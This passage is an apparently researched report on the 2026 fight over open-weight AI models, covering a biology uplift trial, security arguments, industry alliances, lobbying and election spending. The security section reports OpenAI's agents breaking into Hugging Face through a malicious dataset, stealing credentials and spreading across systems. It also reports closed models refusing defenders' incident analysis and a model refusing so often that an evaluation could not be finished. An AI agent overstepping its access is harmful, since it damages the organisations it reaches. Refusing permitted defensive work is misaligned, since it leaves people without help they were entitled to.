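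A single benchmark can be very misleading. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on one test of finding known security flaws, beating both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). All these comparisons also cover only models that developers have released or shared with testers. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic very likely have much better models internally and take months to release them, which makes Chinese developers look closer than they are.

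### Biology and the trial with novices

Amodei's strongest argument about attack and defence concerns biology. He worries that a capable enough model could help somebody quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine programme. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine has to be manufactured and given to people one at a time. Wide access to the same model would therefore do less to help defenders keep up with attackers in biology than in computer security.

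The argument assumes that models give real help in a laboratory, which is harder to establish than their knowledge of textbook biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on the question. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The participants attempted five tasks that together simulated building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received objectives but no protocols, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

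The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which covers anything from a modest hindrance to more than a doubling. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

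Because the control group had the internet, the experiment measured marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds beyond what the internet already makes possible. The researchers had planned for completion rates of roughly 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the experiment had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The result is also weak evidence about later models. Participants started with models including Anthropic's Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. By June 2026 anyone could download GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, a December 2025 model newer than any in the trial. The trial also did not include people with training in biology, who might notice a model's mistakes and ask better questions. In their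 *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Concordia AI and Z.ai expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and modifying such models takes expensive computers and expertise. In other respects the trial was easier than a real attack, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to join the steps together. Hong and colleagues caution against using the trial as a worst-case estimate.

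### Attackers and defenders in computer security

The letter's signatories argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability. Hugging Face had tested this claim in practice about a week before the letter. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes OpenAI's accidental attack on the company. The attacking agents got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's AI-based monitoring raised the alarm.

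To find out what the agents had done, staff needed a model to read more than 17,000 recorded actions, including real attack commands. Closed models refused much of this work, so staff ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own computers and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. This also kept the stolen credentials in the records from going to an outside provider.

The episode supports the signatories, since the safeguards on closed models hindered a defender and an open model was good enough to use instead. OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack, so closed weights had not prevented it. But Hugging Face said it did not see the episode as an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready before an attack. Closed developers could also approve security teams in advance, although a small organisation might not think to apply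 until it was under attack.

The lack of refusals that helped Hugging Face would help an attacker too. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most hacking requests that were openly malicious, but didn't refuse any of ten tasks that involved developing an exploit step by step. According to The Next Web, the nonprofit SaferAI found that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that testers couldn't finish the same kind of evaluation.

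Giving attackers and defenders equally capable models doesn't guarantee equal results, because defenders often have to act on more machines and take longer to do it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos replies that a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both arguments are plausible, and whether attackers or defenders gain more may depend on whether the target is a technology company with its own security staff or a hospital running old software.

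OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that open models with near-leading hacking skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that this warning may be overstated, because Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of the 41 exploit tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20. However, Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended businesses on its own once it had a way in.

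As a compromise, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 and first gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. This gives defenders a head start and only makes the public wait longer, but its value depends on how much defenders can fix before the weights come out.

### Outside scrutiny and dependence on a few providers

The signatories also argue that outsiders can examine open models for flaws, whereas closed ones may fail in ways that nobody outside the company can detect. CAISI, for example, tested GLM-5.2 by downloading it and running it on its own servers, without needing Z.ai's permission. To measure the full abilities of closed American models, it used versions that ordinary customers cannot get, with some safeguards switched off.

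In June 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had limited how useful its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were for building rival frontier models, without telling users when the limits applied. Anthropic had disclosed this in the 319-page document accompanying the models. Willison reported the next day that the company had apologised after an outcry and promised to make the limits visible. People learned of the practice from Anthropic's own disclosure, and a customer who noticed only poor answers would have had trouble proving the cause.

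After someone finds a flaw in an open model, each company that has built on the model has to install the correction itself. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that many products may be built on the same few open models and therefore share the same flaws. Open release can give many people control over a model while leaving them all dependent on the same original training.

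The loss of access to Fable 5 on 12 June illustrates the argument about single points of failure. A script that Willison had left running sent the model a short greeting about once a minute. It got an answer at 6:57 p.m. Pacific time and an error message at 6:59. The cause was a government order, but the effect on customers was the same as that of a technical fault. Nobody could have cut off an open model already on a customer's computers in this way. That protects the customer's access, but it is also the central problem for a regulator trying to stop a dangerous model.

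### What testing could settle

Several of these disagreements are factual and could be tested. Before a model is released, evaluators could measure how much effort it takes to strip its safeguards. They could repeat the biology trial with current models, more participants and an older open model as the baseline. They could give defenders and attackers the same open model in a realistic network and see who gains more. Amodei writes that whether open models pose extra risk "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". The signatories also favour rigorous evaluation.

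Tests of a model are less useful for determining whether open release helps attackers or defenders across a whole society, because that depends on how quickly hospitals update their computers and how well police trace criminals, which can change after the test. Records of actual misuse would help, but the developer of an open model can't collect them. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that no widespread catastrophic misuse of open models had yet occurred, and warned against treating this as evidence of safety.

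The two sides also disagree about how much evidence to demand, and when. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Amodei wants tests before release, when the harm is still hypothetical. Waiting for demonstrated harm avoids holding back models that would have done none, but a published model can't be withdrawn if it turns out to be dangerous. How to weigh a likely small loss against an unlikely disaster depends partly on how much risk people will accept.

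The dispute over concentration of power is even harder to settle by experiment. The signatories fear that a few companies will control a critical technology, and Brookings warns that such companies could shape the rules to keep others out. Amodei most fears an authoritarian government having the most powerful models, and he considers the openness of the weights irrelevant to that danger. Researchers can measure whether open models spread control, for instance by counting how many organisations can afford to run the largest ones. But they cannot determine how much additional risk of a biological attack would be worth accepting to prevent a few companies from controlling AI.

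## How the alliances form, spend and split

AI developers were forming alliances well before the July 2026 letter. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit for companies that build the most capable models. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum works on testing methods and safety frameworks, and its members have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. In December 2023 IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance with more than 50 founding members, including AMD, Intel, Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation and several universities. It develops open datasets, models and safety tools, and promotes open development to policymakers.

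Computer security has also brought open and closed developers together. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia all backed the Coalition for Secure AI when it began in July 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024).

These are standing organisations whose members cooperate on technical work. The alliances of July 2026, by contrast, formed in days. News of possible restrictions alarmed many companies at once, a large sponsor published a text that most of them could accept, and each new signatory made the next easier to recruit. The sponsors could then show officials a list that ranged from chipmakers to food delivery companies.

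### The week before the letter

Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 about a week before the letter and said the model rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) reports that the news rattled investors and led policymakers to talk of a crackdown on Chinese AI.

On Monday 20 July, Axios reported that parts of the Trump administration had repeatedly tried to restrict foreign open models. The trade news site PPC Land lists the measures involved. The Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, which would have cut off unlicensed American access to them, and had circulated draft rules based on its supply-chain powers. Two security offices had considered a public warning. The White House had considered an order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they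 guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.

Officials who feared stifling innovation had stopped all of these plans, but some of them had since left, and Kimi's success had strengthened the case for acting. One of Axios's sources expected slower measures than a ban, such as procurement rules and public pressure. Another, who was anonymous, said that every few months leading AI labs or their allies brought officials a new proposal to ban open models. PPC Land's summary does not identify the labs. Anthropic later said it had never advocated a ban. Both accounts could be true, since the proposals might have come from other companies or from investors.

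On Tuesday 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones and that his officials would look into them. Axios pointed out that the government had no detailed safety standards for American models at the time. The same day, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Axios also reported that week that OpenAI and Anthropic were united in warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Companies that depended on open-weight models now had reason to fear both the government and their largest suppliers of closed models.

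### The letter and its signatories

Microsoft published the letter on Friday 24 July with 25 signatories. Shepard describes Nvidia and Microsoft as joint leaders, while Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, writes that Microsoft "shepherded" it. Jensen Huang gave it most of its publicity. His post had more than 11 million views when Constantin (2026) wrote *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, and PPC Land later reported 63 million. An essay on the Chinese news site 虎嗅 (Huxiu) argues that Microsoft and others had been working towards this position for nearly two years, which would help explain how they had a text ready four days after the Axios report.

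The first 25 signatories included large technology companies (Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Dell and Palantir), model developers such as Mistral and Reflection, and the venture investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. The open-source organizations Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation also signed.

The count overstates how many independent organisations took part. One signatory, the American Innovators Network, is a Washington lobby group that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator set up in 2025 to represent small technology companies. The Huxiu essay points out that both firms also signed. The longer list that Microsoft published later includes both Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub, and both IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat.

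OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Amazon did not sign at first, but two of the first three did within three days. Their signing counts against an early explanation for the absences, although that explanation fits the economic theory well. The State of AI, a news site, wrote that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would all benefit if Washington restricted foreign open-weight competitors. Constantin and the Huxiu essay gave much the same explanation.

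Sam Altman first said he was glad to see support for open-weight models. OpenAI had signed the letter by 25 July, when Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 signatories. The headline of TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* suggests that the company did little to publicize its decision. Google joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). PPC Land's report on Anthropic's reply counted 77 signatories. Willison counted 235 by 2 August, including Amazon, and Microsoft put the total above 270 on 3 August.

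Neither OpenAI nor Google had changed its business over the weekend. Signing had little downside for them, and staying off the list had become awkward because every report on the letter named the missing companies.

The appeal eventually reached many kinds of companies. The Microsoft list includes Uber, DoorDash, Spotify and Comcast, which presumably signed as customers that want cheap models, and security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Although the letter is about American leadership, several signatories are based outside the United States, including Mistral, SAP, Siemens and Japan's Sakana AI. None of the main Chinese developers of open models signed, and the letter doesn't mention China, although possible restrictions on Chinese models prompted it.

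### What the letter asked for and left out

The signatories asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, and to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods. Taxpayers would pay for both, at no cost to the signatories. They also asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, without specifying when a restriction would stop being premature, and to address unlawful copying of closed models through targeted measures that did not restrict ordinary distillation.

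The letter contains no compute threshold or other way of deciding which models a safety rule should cover. It does not address who should pay when a modified model causes harm, and it takes no position on preemption, the question of whether a federal law should override state ones. It praises rigorous evaluation and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) as things that openness makes possible, but does not say whether a developer should have to do them before release.

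Lawmakers have to settle these questions, and a clear answer to any of them would probably have driven signatories away. A small developer such as Arcee AI might accept a testing law that exempted companies of its size, but such a law would do nothing for Meta. OpenAI wanted a national framework for evaluating new models, which some open-weight developers would regard as the very thing that threatens them. The vague wording allowed all of them to sign, but officials can't tell from the list how any of these companies would respond to a particular bill.

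The letter's effect is hard to judge. Axios reported that officials had already rejected several restrictions before the letter was written, so the absence of a ban afterwards is weak evidence of its influence. It may have had more effect on the debate, because companies that wanted stricter rules for open models now had to explain that they did not want to ban them.

### Anthropic's reply and Nvidia's alliance

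Anthropic was the first to have to give that explanation, and Amodei did so in his reply on Monday 27 July. The refusal to sign makes the disagreement look wider than it was. Amodei agreed with the letter about access and customers' control. He also endorsed its approach to distillation, saying he had proposed the same targeted legal and commercial frameworks himself. He wanted mandatory testing, which the signatories had neither requested nor ruled out.

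Anthropic presented that testing as having near-consensus support. Amodei cited the Trump administration's recent moves and industry proposals that would cover the most capable models from any country, while exempting less capable ones from start-ups and universities. He added that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part, which he thought possible because preventing biological attacks is in China's interest too. An American law could not meet that condition alone.

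The dispute also divided the Frontier Model Forum. Of the six companies that belonged to it by 2024, all but Anthropic signed the letter. Neither the Forum nor the AI Alliance is listed as a signatory.

Nvidia launched a second group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, on the same Monday. It is meant to build and share open tools for defending software and AI agents, and it started with more than 30 companies, according to Kelley's *More than 30 companies form open-source AI alliance* (2026). The launch list in w.media's *Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) includes Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Salesforce. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI also joined and planned to publish the weights of its Grok models.

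Members of this alliance contribute software as well as their names. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* describes a framework called NOOA that is meant to make AI agents easier to test, trace and audit. Microsoft contributes a system in which several AI agents look for exploitable bugs and debate whether each one is real. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) cites this technical work as the foundation's reason for joining.

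Nvidia also used the announcement of the alliance to ask regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and to avoid blanket restrictions. Its main example was Hugging Face's investigation of the July attack, which closed models refused to help with. The announcement calls for strong safeguards and rigorous evaluation but, like the letter, leaves open whether the law should require them.

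A later version of the announcement lists about 120 partners, more than three times the number at launch. Meta, Google and OpenAI all signed the letter but are not on the list. AMD, Nvidia's rival in AI chips, is also missing. Companies may have stayed out for many reasons, but joining a group that a competitor founded, and that distributes the competitor's software, is a larger commitment than signing a letter.

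### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July, employees of the leading developers published a statement of their own. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison counted 1,324 five days later. Amodei signed it, as did Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety work at Google DeepMind, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao.

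"Pacing the Frontier" concerns AI systems that do AI research and could speed up their own development beyond what people can understand or control. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing such progress, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026) that they did not want a pause. Nolan called the statement's wording careful and slightly vague in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

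The employees turned to the government because a developer that slows down alone loses customers to those that don't, and the technology arrives almost as soon. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle in game theory where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if they cooperated. A developer loses much less if a government or treaty can verify that everyone has slowed, which is also why companies might ask for a binding rule that they would never adopt voluntarily.

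Altman told reporters on 29 July that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language. OpenAI also published its own statement of support, which thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces. Within about four days, OpenAI had supported both an appeal against premature restrictions on open models and an appeal for tools to slow down frontier AI. The two are compatible as written, but in practice, tools for slowing the whole frontier would also have to work on open-weight developers, including Chinese ones, and on anyone with enough computing power to keep training a published model.

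Most signatories signed as individuals, so the statement does not bind their employers, but it gave politicians something to cite. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called on the developers to agree immediately on a way of pacing themselves, in an open letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). The employees had instead asked for government help with tools for possible later use.

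### Lobbying in Washington

AI companies pay lobbyists, and American law requires them to report how much each quarter. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026, Meta spent $5.99 million, Anthropic $1.97 million, Nvidia $1.25 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. Meta spent more than the other three combined, although its spending had fallen by 15% from the first quarter. Anthropic's spending had risen by 26% and OpenAI's by almost 18%.

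Those changes imply that in the first half of the year Meta spent about $13 million, Anthropic $3.5 million and OpenAI $2.2 million. Compared with the second quarter of 2025, Anthropic's spending had more than doubled and OpenAI's had nearly doubled. The two companies' combined spending was a record for them, but still little more than half of Meta's.

The lobbying totals are a poor measure of the fight over open weights. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has plenty of other business with Congress. OpenAI and Anthropic also reported lobbying on cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement. The disclosures do not show how much the companies spent on each subject or what they asked for, and they leave out most of the cost of open letters, policy staff and think-tank research. They do show that the two closed-weight developers have a larger presence in Washington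 than in 2025, and that Nvidia did not need to outspend them to lead a coalition of over 100 companies.

### Two election networks

Much more money went into elections, mostly through super PACs, which are American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 campaign, according to The Next Web's *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (2026). Two networks dominated, each with one arm supporting Democrats and one supporting Republicans.

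Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. It launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among the largest donors. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, also names the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity as donors. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that by April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million. That total includes affiliated groups. In June, WYSU (2026), a public radio station, put the figure for the main super PAC at more than $75 million.

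Public First wants stronger safeguards. Its best-known backer is Anthropic, which gave $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit tied to three super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The gift was about ten times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the second quarter. Such non-profits generally do not have to name their donors, so the public list of supporters may be incomplete.

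The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Two smaller groups brought his AI-related support to nearly $19 million, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Bores finished a close second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain a nominee opposed to AI safety laws.

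By late June the groups favouring safety rules had outspent their opponents on elections by nearly $28 million to $22 million, as Fortune (2026) reported, even though Leading the Future had raised far more. Leading the Future remained cautious into the autumn. By late October, only 5% of direct spending by all AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept. The same analysis found that Leading the Future had sent over $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, a practice that a watchdog group says breaks disclosure rules. The original article, Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), connects the groups' change of tactics to a backlash in both parties.

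Both networks had excellent records in the primaries. An article reposted by Rep. Lieu's office reported that 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries, with two still to face voters. Every candidate Public First had supported, except Bores, had won. These records are weak evidence of influence. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, points out that industry groups often give modest sums to near-certain winners, which earns goodwill and improves the groups' win rates.

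The competitive races in November are a better test, and White's results cover several in which one of the two networks spent money.

| Race | AI network's spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: over $4 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, in the primary | Buckhout lost |
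| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques, in the primary | Marques lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts, in the primary | Ricketts won |

The industry spent nearly $4.1 million in South Carolina according to White, and $4.8 million according to The Next Web. This was more than it spent on any other competitive general election race. The winner, Annie Andrews, had nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline".

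Public First did somewhat better, but five races are too few to prove much, and some of the spending came months before the general election. Democrats did well nationally, which hurt most Republicans in close races, whoever had paid for their advertisements. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) gives more weight to voters' anger about data centres, which they rejected in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the day of the general election. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million when the campaign ended.

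### Release strategy or attitude to regulation

Election money has not followed release strategy. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anthropic funded opposing networks, although both companies make their money from closed models. Brockman's allies at Leading the Future include Andreessen Horowitz and Perplexity, which were among the first signatories of the open-weights letter. They are some of the most committed defenders of open weights, and they share his wish for lighter rules and fewer state laws.

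The division over the Massachusetts bill was similar. OpenAI and Anthropic both warned about open models that week, but OpenAI endorsed the weaker version of the bill. Judging by the bill and the donations, a company's attitude to regulation predicts its allies better than whether its models are open or closed.

Brockman, however, gave his own money, and OpenAI's corporate positions do not always match his. Attitudes to regulation may also have commercial causes unrelated to whether a developer releases its weights. An investor with stakes in dozens of start-ups has good reason to dislike 50 different state laws, whether or not the start-ups publish their models. Release strategy did predict fairly well who signed the July letter in its first days, when none of the three leading closed-weight developers did. It seems to matter most when the dispute is specifically about open models, and much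 less when it is about whether to regulate AI at all.

### Why the alliances are unstable

The July signatories agreed on what the government should not do. Such agreement holds while a ban seems possible but weakens once officials propose something milder, because each company then has to weigh the proposal against its own costs.

Distillation is the issue in the letter most likely to cause conflict. OpenAI warned policymakers about distillation in the same week that it signed the letter, which defends the practice. It could do both because the letter distinguishes legitimate distillation from unlawful extraction without defining the boundary, an omission that the Huxiu essay criticised. Meta, which was trying to catch up with the leading models, would probably draw the line in a different place from OpenAI. A bill that defined the boundary would force the two companies to argue about it.

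Many members also compete with one another or own stakes in companies on the other side. Google and Amazon design chips that compete with Nvidia's. Amazon and Microsoft signed despite their stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios pointed out that cheap open models could reduce Anthropic's and OpenAI's profits just as both were preparing to go public. If that happens, OpenAI's investors may want it to be less supportive of open models than it was in July.

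The letter doesn't bind its signatories if their interests change. It has no dues or voting rules, and a company that signed it can lobby for a restriction the next day without breaking any promise. Employees can also press their companies to take a different position, as the signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" showed. The election networks have more money and paid staff, but they depend on a few donors, who could reasonably decide from November's results to spend their money elsewhere.

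## What companies' written submissions to governments show

Officials choose the questions in a government consultation, whereas the companies behind the July 2026 letter wrote it themselves and could leave out any question that might divide them. In 2024, for example, an American agency asked companies whether training compute was a good measure of a model's risk, and whether hosting sites should carry models that fail safety standards. The public answers show what several companies wanted well before the alliances of 2026 formed.

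### How consultations work

Before an American agency makes a binding rule, it generally publishes a draft, invites comments and has to consider them. An agency can also collect views earlier, through a request for information. Anyone can respond to either, and most agencies post the comments online. The two main consultations in this section, from 2024 and 2025, came at that earlier stage, so companies were describing the rules they wanted rather than objecting to a draft.

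Researchers code these submissions, which means recording the same features of each one, such as who wrote it, what it asks for and what evidence it cites. Software can count citations fairly reliably. Comparing positions is harder, because two companies may answer different questions or use the same word for different things.

A comment also shows only what a company asked for, and agencies often acknowledge comments without acting on them. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of the references agencies made to comments came with no change to the binding text.

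### The evidence that commenters cite

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined what evidence people and organisations cite when they comment on American AI policy. They gathered 13,698 comments from 40 federal consultations, each of which led to a government response such as a report or guidance. They dropped 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, about four-fifths of which came from individuals, then removed duplicates and files without usable text. They sorted the remaining 2,664 comments by type of author: businesses, trade associations, civil society groups, universities, government bodies and individuals.

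A language model then extracted the citations. The researchers checked its output against 101 hand-annotated comments. About 80% of the citations it extracted were correct, and it found 81% to 90% of those present, depending on the type. The researchers classified the cited sources as research articles, legal sources, government documents or websites.

The study tested for "information capture", in which companies gain influence over regulators by supplying more technical material than anyone else can. It found little sign of this. A business comment of typical length contained about four citations, while comments of the same length from trade associations, government bodies, civil society groups and universities contained between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many. Businesses mostly cited websites; they cited research articles 83% less often and legal sources 94% less often. Universities cited research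 about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, which usually speak for companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses, so companies may be leaving legal arguments to their associations.

Companies were no more likely than other commenters to cite their own work. Thirty-eight organisations made 55% of all self-citations, and only ten of them were businesses. But when businesses cited their own research, 64% of the citations were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

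Tran and colleagues call businesses "issue advocates", who narrow the choices before a regulator, and civil society groups "honest brokers", who widen them. The evidence for these labels is thin. The researchers acknowledge that they did not record which policy options a comment endorsed, and a group can cite many kinds of source to support a single demand. The website category is also very broad and can include a company's own technical reports, which may be the only published evidence about a new model. For instance, five of the seven footnotes in Anthropic's 2025 filing cite the company's own publications or an essay by Dario Amodei.

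The study also groups all businesses together, so readers have to check the filings themselves to see whether open-weight and closed-weight developers ask for different things.

### The 2024 consultation on open weights

In a 2023 executive order, President Biden told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to study the risks and benefits of publishing model weights. The agency asked for comments in February 2024. It received 362, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, which summarises many of them.

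Meta (2024), then the best-known American publisher of model weights, asked the government to restrict open models as little as possible and not to write binding law yet. It wanted common testing standards and argued that rules should focus on how people use a model and divide responsibility among everyone who builds on it. Asked about the executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations, Meta answered that training compute was "not a useful proxy for risk over time", partly because small fine-tuned models could become dangerous with far less computation.

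Meta defended openness less absolutely in the filing than it did in public. It wrote that it was "not dogmatic", that it had held back some models because of their risks, and that publishing a model might not make business sense given the cost of training it. Two years later it kept Muse Spark closed, which was consistent with the filing.

OpenAI (2024) proposed that developers of models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more should assess them for catastrophic risks before release, whether or not they planned to publish the weights. It wanted to exempt developers of cheaper models, arguing that these models were less likely to be dangerous and that the assessment could take up much of a small budget. The requirement would probably have covered Meta's future models too, since Meta cited estimates that training the next generation would cost over $1 billion.

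OpenAI added that testers of an open model should try modifying it as a malicious user might, including by fine-tuning. This makes testing more expensive for open-weight developers, as the theory of raising rivals' costs would predict. But OpenAI did not ask for a law. It supported the voluntary approach of the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, and later followed its own advice by testing maliciously modified versions of gpt-oss.

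Meta knew of no way to regain control of published weights that would hold against a determined, well-resourced group. OpenAI similarly wrote that it could not have stopped state-backed hackers from misusing its models if they had been able to run the weights themselves. The two companies disagreed about how much this mattered for the models of 2024, though less than one might expect, since OpenAI also thought that no current model was especially risky.

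Most of the other company submissions that the Open Source Initiative summarised defended open weights. IBM wanted to preserve open innovation, and Microsoft wanted policies that addressed particular risks with little harm to research. Hugging Face asked for standards that built safety into development and deployment. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta had launched, wanted regulation to follow independent research on marginal risk. Mozilla drafted a joint letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. Google, which published some weights but kept its best models closed, asked for a "rigorous and holistic assessment" of benefits and risks.

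The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz went furthest, telling the agency to be wary of calls to treat open models differently, especially when they came from AI companies that wanted protection from competition. David Sacks later made the same accusation against Anthropic.

In July 2024, the NTIA recommended that the government monitor the risks of open models but not restrict the weights of those then available (NTIA, 2024). It also advised keeping the option of limiting access later if evaluations justified it. Open-weight developers had avoided immediate restrictions, and those who worried about future models had a reason to keep testing them. The comments may have helped produce this compromise, but the evidence may have too, since even OpenAI had reported no severe risk from its own models.

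### The 2025 comments on the AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the new Trump administration asked what its AI Action Plan should contain. It had received 8,755 comments by mid-March, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). The government did not publish them at once, so the news site Tech Policy Press began collecting and summarising them (Lima-Strong 2025, *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy*). The largest companies did not all want the same things (Meyer 2025, *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*). The request was much broader than NTIA's, and companies wrote about energy, copyright and government purchasing as well as safety.

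OpenAI (2025) proposed to the government that companies could volunteer to work with a federal office, which would test models and learn about their risks. In return, they would get "liability protections including preemption" of state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year and argued that complying with them would help China. It called the choice between open and closed models a false one and said the country needed both. A footnote acknowledged that preemption would take an act of Congress, so the administration could not have granted it alone.

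Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) also asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. Google wanted rules to focus on particular uses of AI and to build on existing law. It suggested that technical standards would often work better than thresholds written into law, because standards could keep up with the technology.

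Anthropic (2025) focused on national security. It asked the government to preserve the AI Safety Institute and build the capacity to test any powerful model quickly, including foreign models that anyone could download. If evidence showed that AI posed critical national security risks, it wrote, "developers like Anthropic should be required" to test for them. It did not mention preemption, liability or a training-compute threshold, but it proposed detailed limits on chip exports and recommended export restrictions on "certain model weights". Axios (2025) reported that IBM, by contrast, wanted export controls to cover hardware but not weights, and that it also favoured preempting state laws.

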